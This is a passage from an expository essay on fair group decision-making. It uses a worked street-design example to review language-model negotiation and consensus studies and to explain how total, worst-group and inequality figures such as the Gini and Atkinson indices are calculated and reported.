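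A median is easy to check, and someone already above it can't move it by asking for more. But it also doesn't move when that person really needs more. If the city asked the ten street users how much to spend on ramps, the six majority residents would say 0 and the other four would say 3, so the median would be 0. If the second stage considered only packages close to that median, it would exclude the ramps before the bargaining began. A guaranteed minimum, such as step-free access, would have to apply before the first stage.

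The simulation also measures how satisfied the negotiating stakeholders are, which *Bargaining Over Bias* distinguishes from the later effects on different groups. Suppose a bank's contract allows a five-percentage-point gap in loan approval rates between two groups. Everyone in the negotiation may be satisfied with that figure, but its effect on applicants depends on how the bank's model behaves in use. The applicants may also have had no representative in the negotiation.

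### Does talking help?

Language models can play the parties and negotiate in ordinary language. To test how well they do this, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues adapted a game used to teach negotiation since the 1980s (*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, 2023). Six parties, including a developer, an environmental league and nearby cities that want compensation, bargain over the developer's planned sports complex. They must settle five issues, which allow 720 different deals. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. The developer proposes the final deal, which passes if at least five parties get their minimum, including both parties that have a veto.

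García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, repeated the test with other models, running ten negotiations for each. With GPT-4o mini in every role, eight of the ten ended in a deal, and each deal left one of the six parties below its minimum. In this game, a party's minimum is usually what it gets if the talks fail, so that party would typically have been better off without a deal. The average Gini coefficient was still only 0.11, which most readers would take as a sign of a fair result.

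García and colleagues then ran the game without negotiation. A single copy of GPT-4o mini, playing the developer, read the public description of the game and proposed a deal without hearing from anyone. It succeeded nine times out of ten, again with a Gini coefficient of 0.11. When it could rethink its proposal over six rounds, it succeeded eight times and the coefficient was 0.13. These differences mean little with so few runs, but there is no sign in them that negotiation helped.

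The developer didn't need to hear from the other parties because their preferences were easy to guess. An environmental league, for example, would predictably oppose permanent damage to the harbour. The other parties also had no real vote, since the program accepted a deal on a party's behalf whenever the deal met that party's minimum. They could only try to persuade the developer, which seems to have made little use of what they told it.

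In the basic version of the game, 77 of the 720 possible deals are acceptable, and their Gini coefficients range from 0.04 to 0.26, with an average of 0.14. The negotiated deals were only slightly more equal than a typical acceptable deal. Of the 77 acceptable deals, 62 are Pareto efficient, so once the parties have found an acceptable deal, one party can usually gain only at another's expense. The game therefore mainly tests whether a model can find an acceptable compromise, and hardly tests whether the parties can improve on one together.

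Instructions about how to reason had more effect than communication. GPT-4o mini reached a deal in three out of ten negotiations without them and in eight with the best set. Greedy agents, which García and colleagues told to maximise their own scores, produced the most unequal results. Agents told to sabotage a deal made little difference to inequality, probably because the developer ignored them too.

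These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones are far more capable. Using newer models wouldn't fix the test, though, because they could also infer more from the public description. The game would need private information that nobody can guess and parties that can reject a deal for their own reasons.

When models do influence one another, the influence isn't always helpful. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) lists several known problems in groups of language-model agents, including a bias towards whoever speaks first, dominance by more articulate agents, and conformity that amplifies existing biases. Human meetings have the same problems, but in a simulated negotiation the developer sets the speaking order in code and can easily test whether reversing it changes the outcome.

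Forster and colleagues also describe a study in which Uchoa and colleagues compared a language-model mediator with a voting rule. The mediator could favour marginalised groups, while the voting rule tended to favour overall utility. This is some evidence that a mediator can protect a minority, but the study covers only one voting rule, and other rules can give very different results. Protection that depends on the model's behaviour may also disappear when the developer updates the model, unlike the protection of a veto.

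### Deals made one after another

For *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) interviewed professional humanitarian negotiators, who described building agreements through a sequence of deals between two or a few parties. The researchers turned this process into a family of games, some based on position papers from a climate negotiation exercise. In each turn, one player proposes a deal to another, and whatever they commit to is binding for the rest of the game.

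The order of the deals can determine how much is left for the last party. On the street, the majority residents and the seniors could first commit the city to trees and benches, which both groups want and which cost 7 of the 10 units. If the majority residents then agree with the city's planner to spend the rest on terraces, no money is left for ramps when the wheelchair user comes to negotiate, even though nobody rejected the ramps and neither deal was about them.

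Benac and colleagues compared several ways for a player to judge an unfinished set of commitments. The player can consider only the immediate payoff. It can assume that the goals it wants will be met anyway, which makes it wary of any new commitment that could do harm. Or it can expect others to carry out credible threats, so it accepts short-term losses to secure progress early. No method was best in every kind of game. For example, some goals give no payoff until every required commitment is in place, so a player that considers only immediate payoffs may never start on them.

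A different payoff structure could reverse the ranking of the methods, so one successful negotiation is weak grounds for generalising. Benac and colleagues score each method by the players' total gain compared with no negotiation. A method that gives one player 20 and takes 5 from another therefore scores higher than one that gives each of them 7. The benchmark allows players to pursue fairness, but the comparison reported here uses purely self-interested players who know one another's preferences.

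### One model that simulates the bargain

A developer could have a single model work out what the parties would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should aim for decisions that the people affected would accept under fair conditions, and should approximate those decisions when real negotiation is impractical. The system would follow an established rule for routine decisions and simulate a negotiation for unusual ones with high stakes. Some novel decisions that affect many parties would still need actual bargaining.

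In their formal version, the system chooses the method m that maximises the expected value of

(product of everyone's gains under m) − (cost of using m).

The product is the quantity that the Nash bargaining solution maximizes, and the cost covers things like computing time and asking people questions. Subtracting the cost from the product makes the decision to run a simulation depend on the scales people use for their answers, a problem the Nash solution itself avoids. Suppose a simple rule leads to ABC on the street, while a simulated negotiation would lead to ACD. With equal groups and an unbuilt street as the default, the products are 48 and 245, so the simulation is worth running at a cost of up to 197 units. If the wheelchair user had answered on a scale ten times as long, that limit would rise to 1,970, although the choice between ABC and ACD would stay the same.

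Levine and colleagues tested simulated negotiation on 240 short cases in which an AI agent must decide whether to break a common rule. In one, the agent needs a protected file from a research collaborator nobody can reach. Following the rule was right in the 120 easy cases. In the 120 hard ones, breaking it would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule normally protects. Models that followed rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost perfect on both but produced the most text. Models that first chose between the two approaches fell in between on accuracy and amount of text.

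The near-perfect score shows that a model can reason this way when prompted, but not that real people would agree with the result, because Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and set the correct answers using the same idea of a simulated bargain. The extra guidance helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most, so stronger models may need it less.

The hard cases also contain little conflict between the parties. The collaborator, for example, would presumably be glad for the agent to open the file. In the street example, however, the majority residents lose 3 units each if the city builds ACD instead of ABC, so a model that simulates their negotiation with the wheelchair user has to determine who concedes. That requires a default outcome and an assumption about bargaining power, and the hard cases don't test how the model would choose either.

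Levine and colleagues suggest a way to involve people again. Several AI systems could each argue for a different stakeholder, and a human committee could accept or reject the outcome. Developers could then train a model on the accepted outcomes. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) also proposes negotiation between agents to align language models when stakeholders' values conflict.

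### Statements that a group can accept

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to help real people find common ground. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and a voting procedure picks one. The members criticise it, and the model revises it. When Tessler and colleagues tested the system in 2024 with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

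Real people wrote the opinions and judged the results, so this is stronger evidence than a simulation can provide. But they agreed only on a statement, not on a decision that would require some of them to give something up. In a test closer to the street's problem, a group would choose a package and then spend the money on it.

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2026) object that people vote only after the language model has written the options. The model therefore controls which compromises people can consider, and nobody can see why it left others out. Blair and Larson instead apply a fairness criterion while generating the statement. For each person, they prompt a language model with that person's opinion and use the probability that it would write a given statement as the person's utility. They then search for the statement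 that makes the lowest utility in the group as high as possible (maximin).

In the paper's example, one person wants solar power and another wants nuclear power. A statement in favour of a diverse clean-energy portfolio gets probabilities of 0.56 and 0.63 from the two models, while one that prioritises solar gets 0.49 and 0.14, so the method chooses the portfolio statement. The search looks several words ahead because picking the most acceptable next word each time could produce vague phrases that commit nobody to anything.

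Blair and Larson also describe a version that chooses a statement by lottery, with probabilities set to maximise the product of utilities. They prove that this lottery is in the core when groups are given shares of the probability instead of a budget. As opinions grew more polarised in a small simulation, it became easier for some group to improve on the statement with the highest total utility, but never on the lottery.

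For single statements, they compared methods on three issues from the Habermas Machine's data. They measured each statement's perplexity for the person it suited least. A perplexity of 3 means that each word was about as hard for the model to predict as a choice among three equally likely words, so lower is better. Their best search method averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts, 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine built on the same language model, and 15.69 for the original machine's statements.

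The comparison favours Blair and Larson's method, because it searches directly for a low score on the measure and the same language model writes and scores the statements. A much larger model wrote the original machine's statements, so they may score badly simply because their style is different. No participants compared the statements, so it is unknown whether people would prefer the new ones. Blair and Larson recommend using the results as material for further discussion rather than as binding decisions.

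### Whether a model can speak for a group

A simulated negotiation is reliable only if the simulated parties accurately represent the real ones. Suppose the model that plays the wheelchair user swaps two values, giving benches 6 and ramps 1. With equal groups and an unbuilt street as the default, the product of gains is now 8 × 6 × 6 = 288 for ABC and 5 × 7 × 7 = 245 for ACD, so the Nash solution picks ABC. The worst-off group's utility would be 6 in the simulation, but the actual wheelchair user would get 1.

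The available evidence suggests that such errors are common. Blair and Larson tested how well their measure predicts what people think. They used data from 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Statements to which the model assigned a high probability, given a person's opinion, tended to get higher ratings from that person, but the relationship was fairly weak. It became stronger as the model received more of the person's writing, so longer interviews might produce better representatives.

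When GPT-4o played the participants in PRISM-X, it did little better than chance at picking an individual's favourite chatbot. Forster and colleagues cite evidence that giving a model a persona introduces biases, including favouritism towards the persona's group. A model playing a wheelchair user might therefore argue forcefully for things that real wheelchair users don't want.

Members of a group also disagree with one another, as the American and German ratings of chatbot answers showed. A fair test would have the model predict some of the members' choices without seeing them, then compare its accuracy with how well one member's choices predict another's. If the model does worse than a randomly chosen member, the city should ask a member instead. The test should include choices where the group's members differ from everyone else, since a model can score well on the rest by predicting what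 the average person would choose.

People could also correct their representative before it negotiates. The wheelchair user would need a minute to notice that the numbers for benches and ramps were swapped. Checking the numbers is much less work than attending every meeting and would catch the worst mistakes, but only for people the developer had thought to contact.

### Designing a better trial

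A convincing trial would give every method the same packages, budget and default outcome, and tell participants in advance what that default is if they don't agree. Some groups would negotiate in person. For others, a formula would choose a package using the utilities participants reported, once by the highest total and once by the Nash solution. Others would get a proposal from a single language model that had read only the public description. If the groups that negotiated do no better than those that used a formula, the benefit comes from the packages or the formula. If the single model does as well as every other method, the answer was too easy to guess.

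The trial would also need many more people with unusual needs than earlier studies had. *Street Review*, for example, included two people with mobility impairments. Suppose wheelchair users rate the chosen package on a four-point scale, their ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and the researchers want to detect a half-point difference between two methods. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, they need about 63 wheelchair users for each method. If every negotiation includes one wheelchair user, that means 63 negotiations per method, since people in the same negotiation share its result and don't count as independent cases.

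Participants should judge the chosen package without knowing which method produced it, because people may like a result better when they helped to reach it. That feeling has some value, so the researchers could ask again after revealing the method and report both answers. They should also include every failed negotiation in the results, scored at the default outcome. Otherwise a method that reaches agreement only in easy cases will look better than it is.

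Finally, the negotiation has to determine what the city actually builds. People may give way easily over an imaginary ramp, and a refusal means little if the city can build what it likes anyway. The researchers would also have to return after construction, because a resident who accepted ACD on paper may find the new ramp too steep to use.

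## How should total, worst-group and inequality figures be reported together?

Whatever method a city or developer uses to choose a package, it has to report the result, and different summaries of the same result can support opposite conclusions. The Montreal pilot reported total utility, worst-group utility, a low percentile and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. The main figures for the street with ten users are as follows.

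| Package | Utilities (M, S, W) | Mean per person | Sum over groups | Worst group | Gini over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 8, 6, 1 | 6.7 | 15 | 1 (W) | 0.311 |
| ABD | 7, 3, 6 | 5.7 | 16 | 3 (S) | 0.167 |
| ACD | 5, 7, 7 | 5.8 | 19 | 5 (M) | 0.070 |
| BCD | 4, 5, 7 | 4.6 | 16 | 4 (M) | 0.125 |

The mean per person mostly reflects the six majority residents, while the sum over groups gives the wheelchair user as much weight as all six together. Neither figure shows how utility is spread. ABD and BCD have the same sum, but the seniors get 3 from ABD, while everyone gets at least 4 from BCD.

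The worst-group figure leaves out everyone else. ACD would still score 5 if the seniors and the wheelchair user dropped from 7 to 5. The worst group's name belongs next to the number because different packages have different worst groups, and under ACD it is the majority.

ACD beats ABD and BCD in all four summary columns, but majority residents still have a reason to prefer ABD, which gives each of them 2 units more than ACD does. This difference appears only in the groups' own utilities.

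### Calculating the Gini coefficient

Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, gives the usual formula. For n groups with utilities x₁ to xₙ,

Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × mean).

Under ABC, the pairwise differences between the three groups are 2, 7 and 5, which add up to 14. The Gini formula counts each pair in both directions, so the numerator is 28. The groups' mean is 5, so the denominator is 2 × 9 × 5 = 90, and the Gini coefficient is 28/90, or 0.311.

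With n groups and no negative utilities, the Gini coefficient can't exceed 1 − 1/n, though people often describe it as running from 0 to 1. It reaches this limit when one group gets everything, which gives 0.667 for three groups and 0.833 for six. A planner comparing a report on three groups with one on six should therefore not treat equal coefficients as equal inequality.

The coefficient also depends on whether it covers groups or individual users. Over the ten users, it is 0.139 for ABC, 0.153 for ABD, 0.083 for ACD and 0.091 for BCD. ABC now looks more equal than ABD, because the wheelchair user appears in only 9 of the 45 pairs of users.

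The Gini coefficient doesn't measure how well anyone is doing. If all three groups got 1, it would be 0, and the result would beat every package in the table by this measure alone. It also doesn't show whether anyone fell below a minimum they needed. In the negotiation game that García and colleagues ran, GPT-4o mini's most successful setup had an average Gini of only 0.11, but none of its ten negotiations produced a deal that met all six parties' minimums.

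### Zeros, units and the ends of the scale

If every group's utility under ABC rose by 10, to 18, 16 and 11, the gaps between groups would still be 2, 7 and 5, but the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.311 to 0.104 because the mean would triple. Multiplying every utility by 10 would leave the Gini coefficient unchanged, a property Cowell calls scale independence. Some other measures, such as the variance, instead have translation independence, meaning they don't change when the same amount is added to every utility.

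The right property depends on what someone finds objectionable about inequality. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Temkin compares a society where some people are at level 2,000 and others at 1,000 with one where the levels are 20 and 10. He finds it hard to deny that the first is more unequal, since the gap is 1,000 instead of 10. If the two groups are equally large, the Gini coefficient is 0.167 in both societies.

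A planner who uses the Gini coefficient therefore needs a meaningful zero, such as an unbuilt street. Measuring from a baseline can provide one, but some values may then be negative. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) measures a model's benefit to each person relative to choosing at random between two options. If the options are ABC and ACD, a coin toss gives the three groups 6.5, 6.5 and 4 on average. Compared with that, ABC gives them +1.5, −0.5 and −3. The formula then produces meaningless Gini values of −1.5 for ABC and +1.5 for ACD.

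Like the sum, the Gini coefficient requires scores that are comparable between people. If the wheelchair user answered on a scale ten times as long, the Gini over groups would be 0.111 for ABC and 0.528 for ACD, so ABC, the package without ramps, would look far more equal.

Ratings and percentages create another difficulty because they have a maximum as well as a minimum. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2022), in *Inequality measurement for bounded variables*, note that such data can describe either what people have or what they lack. For instance, a health agency can report the share of children with a vaccination or the share without one. Both contain the same information, but switching from one to the other can change which of two situations has the higher Gini coefficient.

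In the street example, whether ACD or BCD is more equal depends on whether we measure each group's utility or its shortfall from the maximum. Nobody could get more than 8 even if the city built all four measures, so 8 is a reasonable maximum. The Gini coefficient for utility is 0.070 under ACD and 0.125 under BCD, so ACD is more equal. The groups fall short of 8 by 3, 1 and 1 under ACD and by 4, 3 and 1 under BCD. The Gini coefficient for these shortfalls is 0.267 under ACD and 0.250 under BCD, so BCD is more equal by this measure.

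Inequality also shrinks automatically near either end of a bounded scale. If three groups average 7.5 out of 8, the widest possible split is 8, 8 and 6.5, which has a Gini of only 0.044. Permanyer and colleagues propose dividing the observed inequality by the maximum possible for that average. If the groups had 7.75, 7.75 and 7, the ordinary Gini would be 0.022 and the adjusted one 0.5. They applied this method to differences between countries in child survival and education since 1950. As average levels rose, the ordinary Gini fell steadily, but the adjusted one rose in periods when the average was nearing its upper limit.

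Rescaling scores within each scenario also makes them misleading to compare across scenarios. The Montreal pilot's low-percentile figure rose from 0.86 to 1.00, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values within that scenario. On the street, the same method would turn the lowest utility in the table, 1, into 0 and the highest, 8, into 1. If utilities on another street ranged from 7 to 8, a group with 7 would also score 0, and a reader comparing the two streets would think this group was as badly off as the wheelchair user under ABC. Rescaling also moves the zero point, which raises ABC's Gini from 0.311 to 0.389.

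### Small groups and noisy minimums

The worst-group figure depends on how a planner draws the groups. If the seniors and the wheelchair user form one group of four, its average utility under ABC is (3 × 6 + 1) / 4 = 4.75. The worst-group figure then rises from 1 to 4.75 and the Gini over groups falls from 0.311 to 0.127, although nobody's utility has changed.

Using smaller groups avoids this but makes the estimates less reliable, especially the minimum, which tends to come from a group whose ratings were low by chance. Suppose six groups all have a true average of 3, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. With two raters per group, about as many as in Montreal, the lowest of the six observed averages will be around 2.1. With fifty raters per group, it will be around 2.8. A city that compared these two figures would wrongly see a large difference in the worst group's situation.

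A worst-group figure therefore needs an interval. With two raters and the same standard deviation, a group's 95% interval extends 1.4 points in each direction, which covers most of a four-point scale. The usual interval for whichever group comes last isn't enough, because with six independent groups there is a 26% chance that at least one of the six 95% intervals misses its true value. A simple correction is to give each group a 99.2% interval, so that all six intervals contain their true values at least 95% of the time.

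All ten users of the street answer, so there is no sampling error, but people may answer differently if asked again. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is independent between people, the majority's average is accurate to within about 0.4 and the wheelchair user's single answer to within about 1. The gap between 1 and 7 is far too large to be explained by this variation.

Publishing a figure for a group of one reveals that person's answers. The city could ask for their permission or pool wheelchair users from many streets. But pooling would again let good results on one street hide bad results on another, so the city should at least check each street's results internally.

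### Low percentiles

A percentile is less sensitive to a single odd answer than the minimum. The twentieth percentile is the utility of the person one fifth of the way up from the worst-off, which among the street's ten users is the second-lowest utility. It is 6 for ABC, 5 for ACD, 4 for BCD and 3 for ABD, so ABC comes first. But the wheelchair user is below the cut-off, so the figure for ABC would still be 6 if it left them with −50.

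A percentile can protect a minority only if the minority is larger than the share of people below the cut-off. Averaging everyone below the cut-off is safer. For example, the two worst-off users average 3.5 under ABC and 5 under ACD.

*Who Should We Listen to More* (2026) reports results for the tail of a population alongside its mean. For one standard training method tested on four sets of simulated people, mean utility was 83.3% to 83.7% and tail utility was 78.9% to 79.2%. Reporting only the mean would leave out this gap of more than four points.

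Percentiles can also show growth and inequality at once. In Cowell's figures for American household incomes between 1974 and 2004, the tenth percentile rose by 12% after inflation and the ninetieth by 45%. The ratio between them, a popular measure of inequality, rose from 8.6 to 11.1. Low incomes grew and so did inequality, so a reader who saw only the tenth percentile or only the ratio would miss one of these changes.

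### The Atkinson index

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a measure in 1970 that makes the user choose how much inequality matters. It starts from a question: what level of utility, if everyone had it, would be as good overall as the actual distribution? *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) calls this level the equally distributed equivalent. The index is

1 − (equally distributed equivalent) / mean.

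The equivalent comes from the family of welfare functions that runs from the average to the minimum. The inequality aversion parameter ε sets the power p = 1 − ε. At ε = 0 the equivalent is the average, so the index is always 0. At ε = 1 the equivalent is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n values.

For ABC over groups, the product of the utilities is 8 × 6 × 1 = 48, and its cube root is 3.63. With ε = 1, these utilities are only as good as giving every group 3.63. The mean is 5, so the index is 1 − 3.63/5 = 0.27. Someone with this degree of inequality aversion would accept an average up to 27% lower if every group had the same utility.

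| Package | Index at ε = 0.5 | At ε = 1 | At ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| ABD | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| ACD | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| BCD | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Atkinson Index* states that the parameter ε makes the measure normative because it determines how much weight the lower end of the distribution gets. The Gini coefficient also involves a judgement about which differences matter most, but its formula has no such parameter, so it is easier to mistake for a neutral fact.

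Over persons, ABC is more equal than ABD by the Gini coefficient but less equal by the Atkinson index at ε = 1, which is 0.11 for ABC and 0.06 for ABD. The worst-off tenth of users has 1.5% of all utility under ABC and 5.3% under ABD. But the worst-off three tenths have 19% under ABC and only 16% under ABD, because ABD gives each of the three seniors so little. The Atkinson index is more sensitive to the wheelchair user's utility of 1 under ABC. When distributions cross in this way, deciding which is more equal requires a judgement about whose shortfall matters more.

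The Atkinson index also needs comparable units and a meaningful zero. At ε = 1 or above, a single utility of 0 raises the index to its maximum of 1, however well everyone else does.

### The levelling-down objection

A city could reduce ACD's Gini coefficient from 0.070 to 0 by making the benches and ramps worse until the seniors and the wheelchair user each got 5, like the majority residents. The total over groups would fall from 19 to 15, and nobody would gain. If inequality is bad in itself, this change is an improvement in at least one respect, which many philosophers find absurd. In Temkin's version of the example, half the people in a world are blind, and blinding the rest would make it more equal.

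An egalitarian can reply that equality is only one value among several, and that levelling down makes the street more equal but worse overall because it destroys so much utility. The egalitarian then doesn't have to recommend the change, but a critic can answer that nothing about it is good, not even the added equality.

Another response is prioritarianism, which gives up equality as a goal and holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, levelling down has no value because it helps no one. Temkin considers prioritarianism plausible but denies that it is a form of egalitarianism, since it isn't about how people compare with each other. Under prioritarianism, a huge gain for the best-off is also an improvement if nobody else loses anything, however much inequality it creates.

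Temkin defends the idea that inequality is bad in itself. He argues that the objection relies on the general principle that an outcome can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. This principle is hard to square with choices that determine who will exist. If a policy leads to future people with poor lives, and different people with better lives would have existed without it, the policy may be worse for no one in particular, yet many would call the result worse. Temkin also thinks it can matter whether people fare as they deserve, even when correcting a mismatch would benefit nobody.

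However, Temkin notes that the principle also provides much of the support for Pareto efficiency. Anyone who rejects it needs a different reason to object when a city wastes money that could have helped someone.

Levelling down happens in machine learning too. Many methods for making a model fairer reduce the gap between groups on some measure, such as the share of actual cancers that a screening model detects. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) applied three definitions of fairness in turn, using FairLearn, a popular fairness toolkit, and a standard dataset for predicting income. Each time, results improved for the group that had been doing worse and got worse for the group that had been doing better. They cite another study in which most fairness methods for computer vision narrowed the gap while lowering the average detection rate for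 every group.

Some of those losses might have been unavoidable, and Mittelstadt and colleagues say that the drop alone doesn't prove levelling down. But standard reports give only the gap. Suppose a screening model detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. A developer could close the gap by bringing both groups to 90%, 80% or 70%, and the report would show the same reduction from 20 points to 0 in each case. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum rate for every group instead, so that a developer can meet the requirement only by improving results for the groups below it.

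People on every side of the philosophical dispute need to know the groups' levels. An egalitarian who also values utility has to weigh the gap between groups against the total, and a prioritarian does not use the gap.

### The price of fairness

Choosing a more equal package can lower the total. The price of fairness is the share of the highest possible total that this choice gives up. Summed over people, the total is 67 for ABC and 58 for ACD, so the price of fairness for ACD is 9/67, or about 13%.

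*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) studies how a health programme might allocate a limited number of blood-sugar monitors to patients with diabetes. It illustrates the trade-off with two groups and two units of budget. The first group starts with a utility of 1 and gains 2 for each unit it receives, while the second starts with 4 and gains 4 per unit.

| What the planner maximises | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total | Gini |
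|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 12 | 13 | 0.42 |
| Product | 3 | 8 | 11 | 0.23 |
| Minimum | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0.06 |

Maximizing the product of utilities lowers the total by 15%, and maximizing the minimum lowers it by 31%. Giving up the first 2 units of total utility raises the lower utility from 1 to 3, but giving up another 2 raises it only from 3 to 4. A single percentage doesn't show how quickly this trade-off worsens.

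In their simulation of diabetes care, Killian and colleagues found policies that made outcomes about three times more balanced across groups while keeping 90% of the maximum efficiency gains. This suggests that fairness can require giving up little efficiency, at least when a planner can spread many small resources over time. In the street example, the planner has only four packages to choose from, so it can't make such fine adjustments.

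The price also depends on whether the planner adds up groups or users, and on whether the loss is measured against the total or against the gains from agreement. Over groups, ACD has the highest total, so its price is zero and the price of ABC is 21%. Over users, if each group would otherwise spend its own share of the budget, the ten users would have 49 units without an agreement. ABC adds 18 and ACD adds 9, so the price of ACD is half of the available gains, or 13% of the total. An opponent of ramps could therefore truthfully cite 50%, while a supporter could truthfully cite 0%.

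Only the majority residents lose when the city moves from ABC to ACD, so the word "price" can also mislead by suggesting that everyone does.

### Levels and gains for each group

A group's final score doesn't show how much the group gained from a procedure. Researchers usually grade methods that adapt a language model to a chosen group's opinions by how well the adapted model matches the group. But the model may have already matched some groups well before the adaptation, so *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) compares how much each group gains from the same budget. It found that the gains were unequal across groups. The paper also recommends reporting what else about the model changed, and treats the gains as a diagnostic rather than a verdict on fairness.

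It is also useful to compare each group's welfare with the best result feasible for that group, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* does. With this benchmark, a group whose best feasible result is modest doesn't look neglected just because its welfare is low. For ABC, the possible comparisons are as follows.

| Comparison | Each M | Each S | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 8 | 6 | 1 |
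| Gain over an unbuilt street | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Gain over each group spending its share | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of own best package | 100% | 86% | 14% |

The seniors would have had their 6 without an agreement, so they gain nothing from it, even though the figure looks good. The wheelchair user does badly on every comparison.

Reporting each group's gain as a percentage of its own best possible gain doesn't show how large the gain or loss is. A group that could gain at most 0.1 scores 0% if it gets nothing, and so does a group that could have gained 7. Han and colleagues favour such percentages because units may not be comparable across groups. Where units are comparable, as in the street example, a report should also give the absolute gains.

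### Dashboards and composite indices

A dashboard shows several figures side by side, while a composite index combines them into one. A dashboard makes conflicts visible but doesn't settle the decision. In the street example, it narrows the choice to ABC, which has the highest mean per person, and ACD, which leads on everything else. Counting the measures each option wins is not a sound way to choose between them, because ACD's three wins largely reflect the wheelchair user getting 7 instead of 1. Someone could add three more inequality measures and make ACD appear to win by six to one.

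A dashboard also lets people pick the figure that suits them after they have seen the results. This is the best argument for a composite, because its designers have to decide how much each figure counts and apply the same weights to every option.

Those weights are easy to overlook once the index is a single number. In 1976 the economist Amartya Sen proposed a well-known composite for incomes, which multiplies the mean by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. If the planner calculates the mean and the Gini coefficient over persons, ABC scores 5.8 and ACD 5.3, but over groups ABC scores 3.4 and ACD 5.9. A resident who sees only that ABC has the higher "inequality-adjusted utility" can't tell that the result depends on whether the planner used persons or groups.

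*GTAlign* (2025) trains a language model with a reward that combines two scores, one for the user's welfare and one for the model's. It compares rewarding each score alone, a weighted sum, and a Cobb–Douglas formula, which multiplies the scores after raising each to a power. The Cobb–Douglas reward produced the highest "social welfare", with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks. But social welfare is itself a composite, and including the model's welfare in it is a substantial choice. The paper also reports user welfare and model welfare separately, along with several measures of Pareto efficiency, so readers who reject the composite can still use the results.

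A composite score is easier to trust if its designers publish the weights at which the decision would change. For example, a planner might combine mean utility per person with worst-group utility. ABC wins only if the mean gets more than 82% of the weight, and otherwise ACD wins. People who disagree about whether the mean should get 40% or 60% then know they don't have to settle it, because ACD wins either way.

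### A reporting format

A planner can avoid much of the dispute by reporting the results in a dashboard and making the decision by a rule announced beforehand. For the street, a full report of ACD, with ABC as the alternative, would fit in a short table.

| Item | Report for ACD |
|---|---|
| Utility of every group | M 5, S 7, W 7 (ABC: 8, 6, 1) |
| Group sizes | 6, 3, 1 |
| Scale and zero | Same units for everyone; 0 is an unbuilt street |
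| Default | Nothing built |
| Total over persons | 58 (ABC: 67) |
| Total over groups | 19 (ABC: 15) |
| Worst group | Majority residents, 5; interval 4.6 to 5.4 |
| Inequality | Gini over groups 0.070, where the maximum is 0.667 |
| Who lost compared with ABC | Six majority residents, 3 units each |
| Decision rule | Highest total over persons, if every group gets at least 3 |

The interval assumes the variation in repeated answers described earlier. With many groups, the utilities may need a separate page, but the report should always include them, because readers can recalculate every other figure from the utilities and group sizes. One inequality measure is enough, because readers can calculate others from the same data.

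The city should publish the groups, the zero point and the decision rule before it collects anyone's answers. Otherwise, a planner who wants ACD could set a minimum of 3 after seeing that ABC gives the wheelchair user only 1, and a planner who wants ABC could drop the minimum. To show how sensitive the result is, the city should also report that any minimum above 1 and up to 5 leads to ACD, while a minimum of 1 or less leads to ABC. No package meets a minimum above 5, so the rule must also cover that case.
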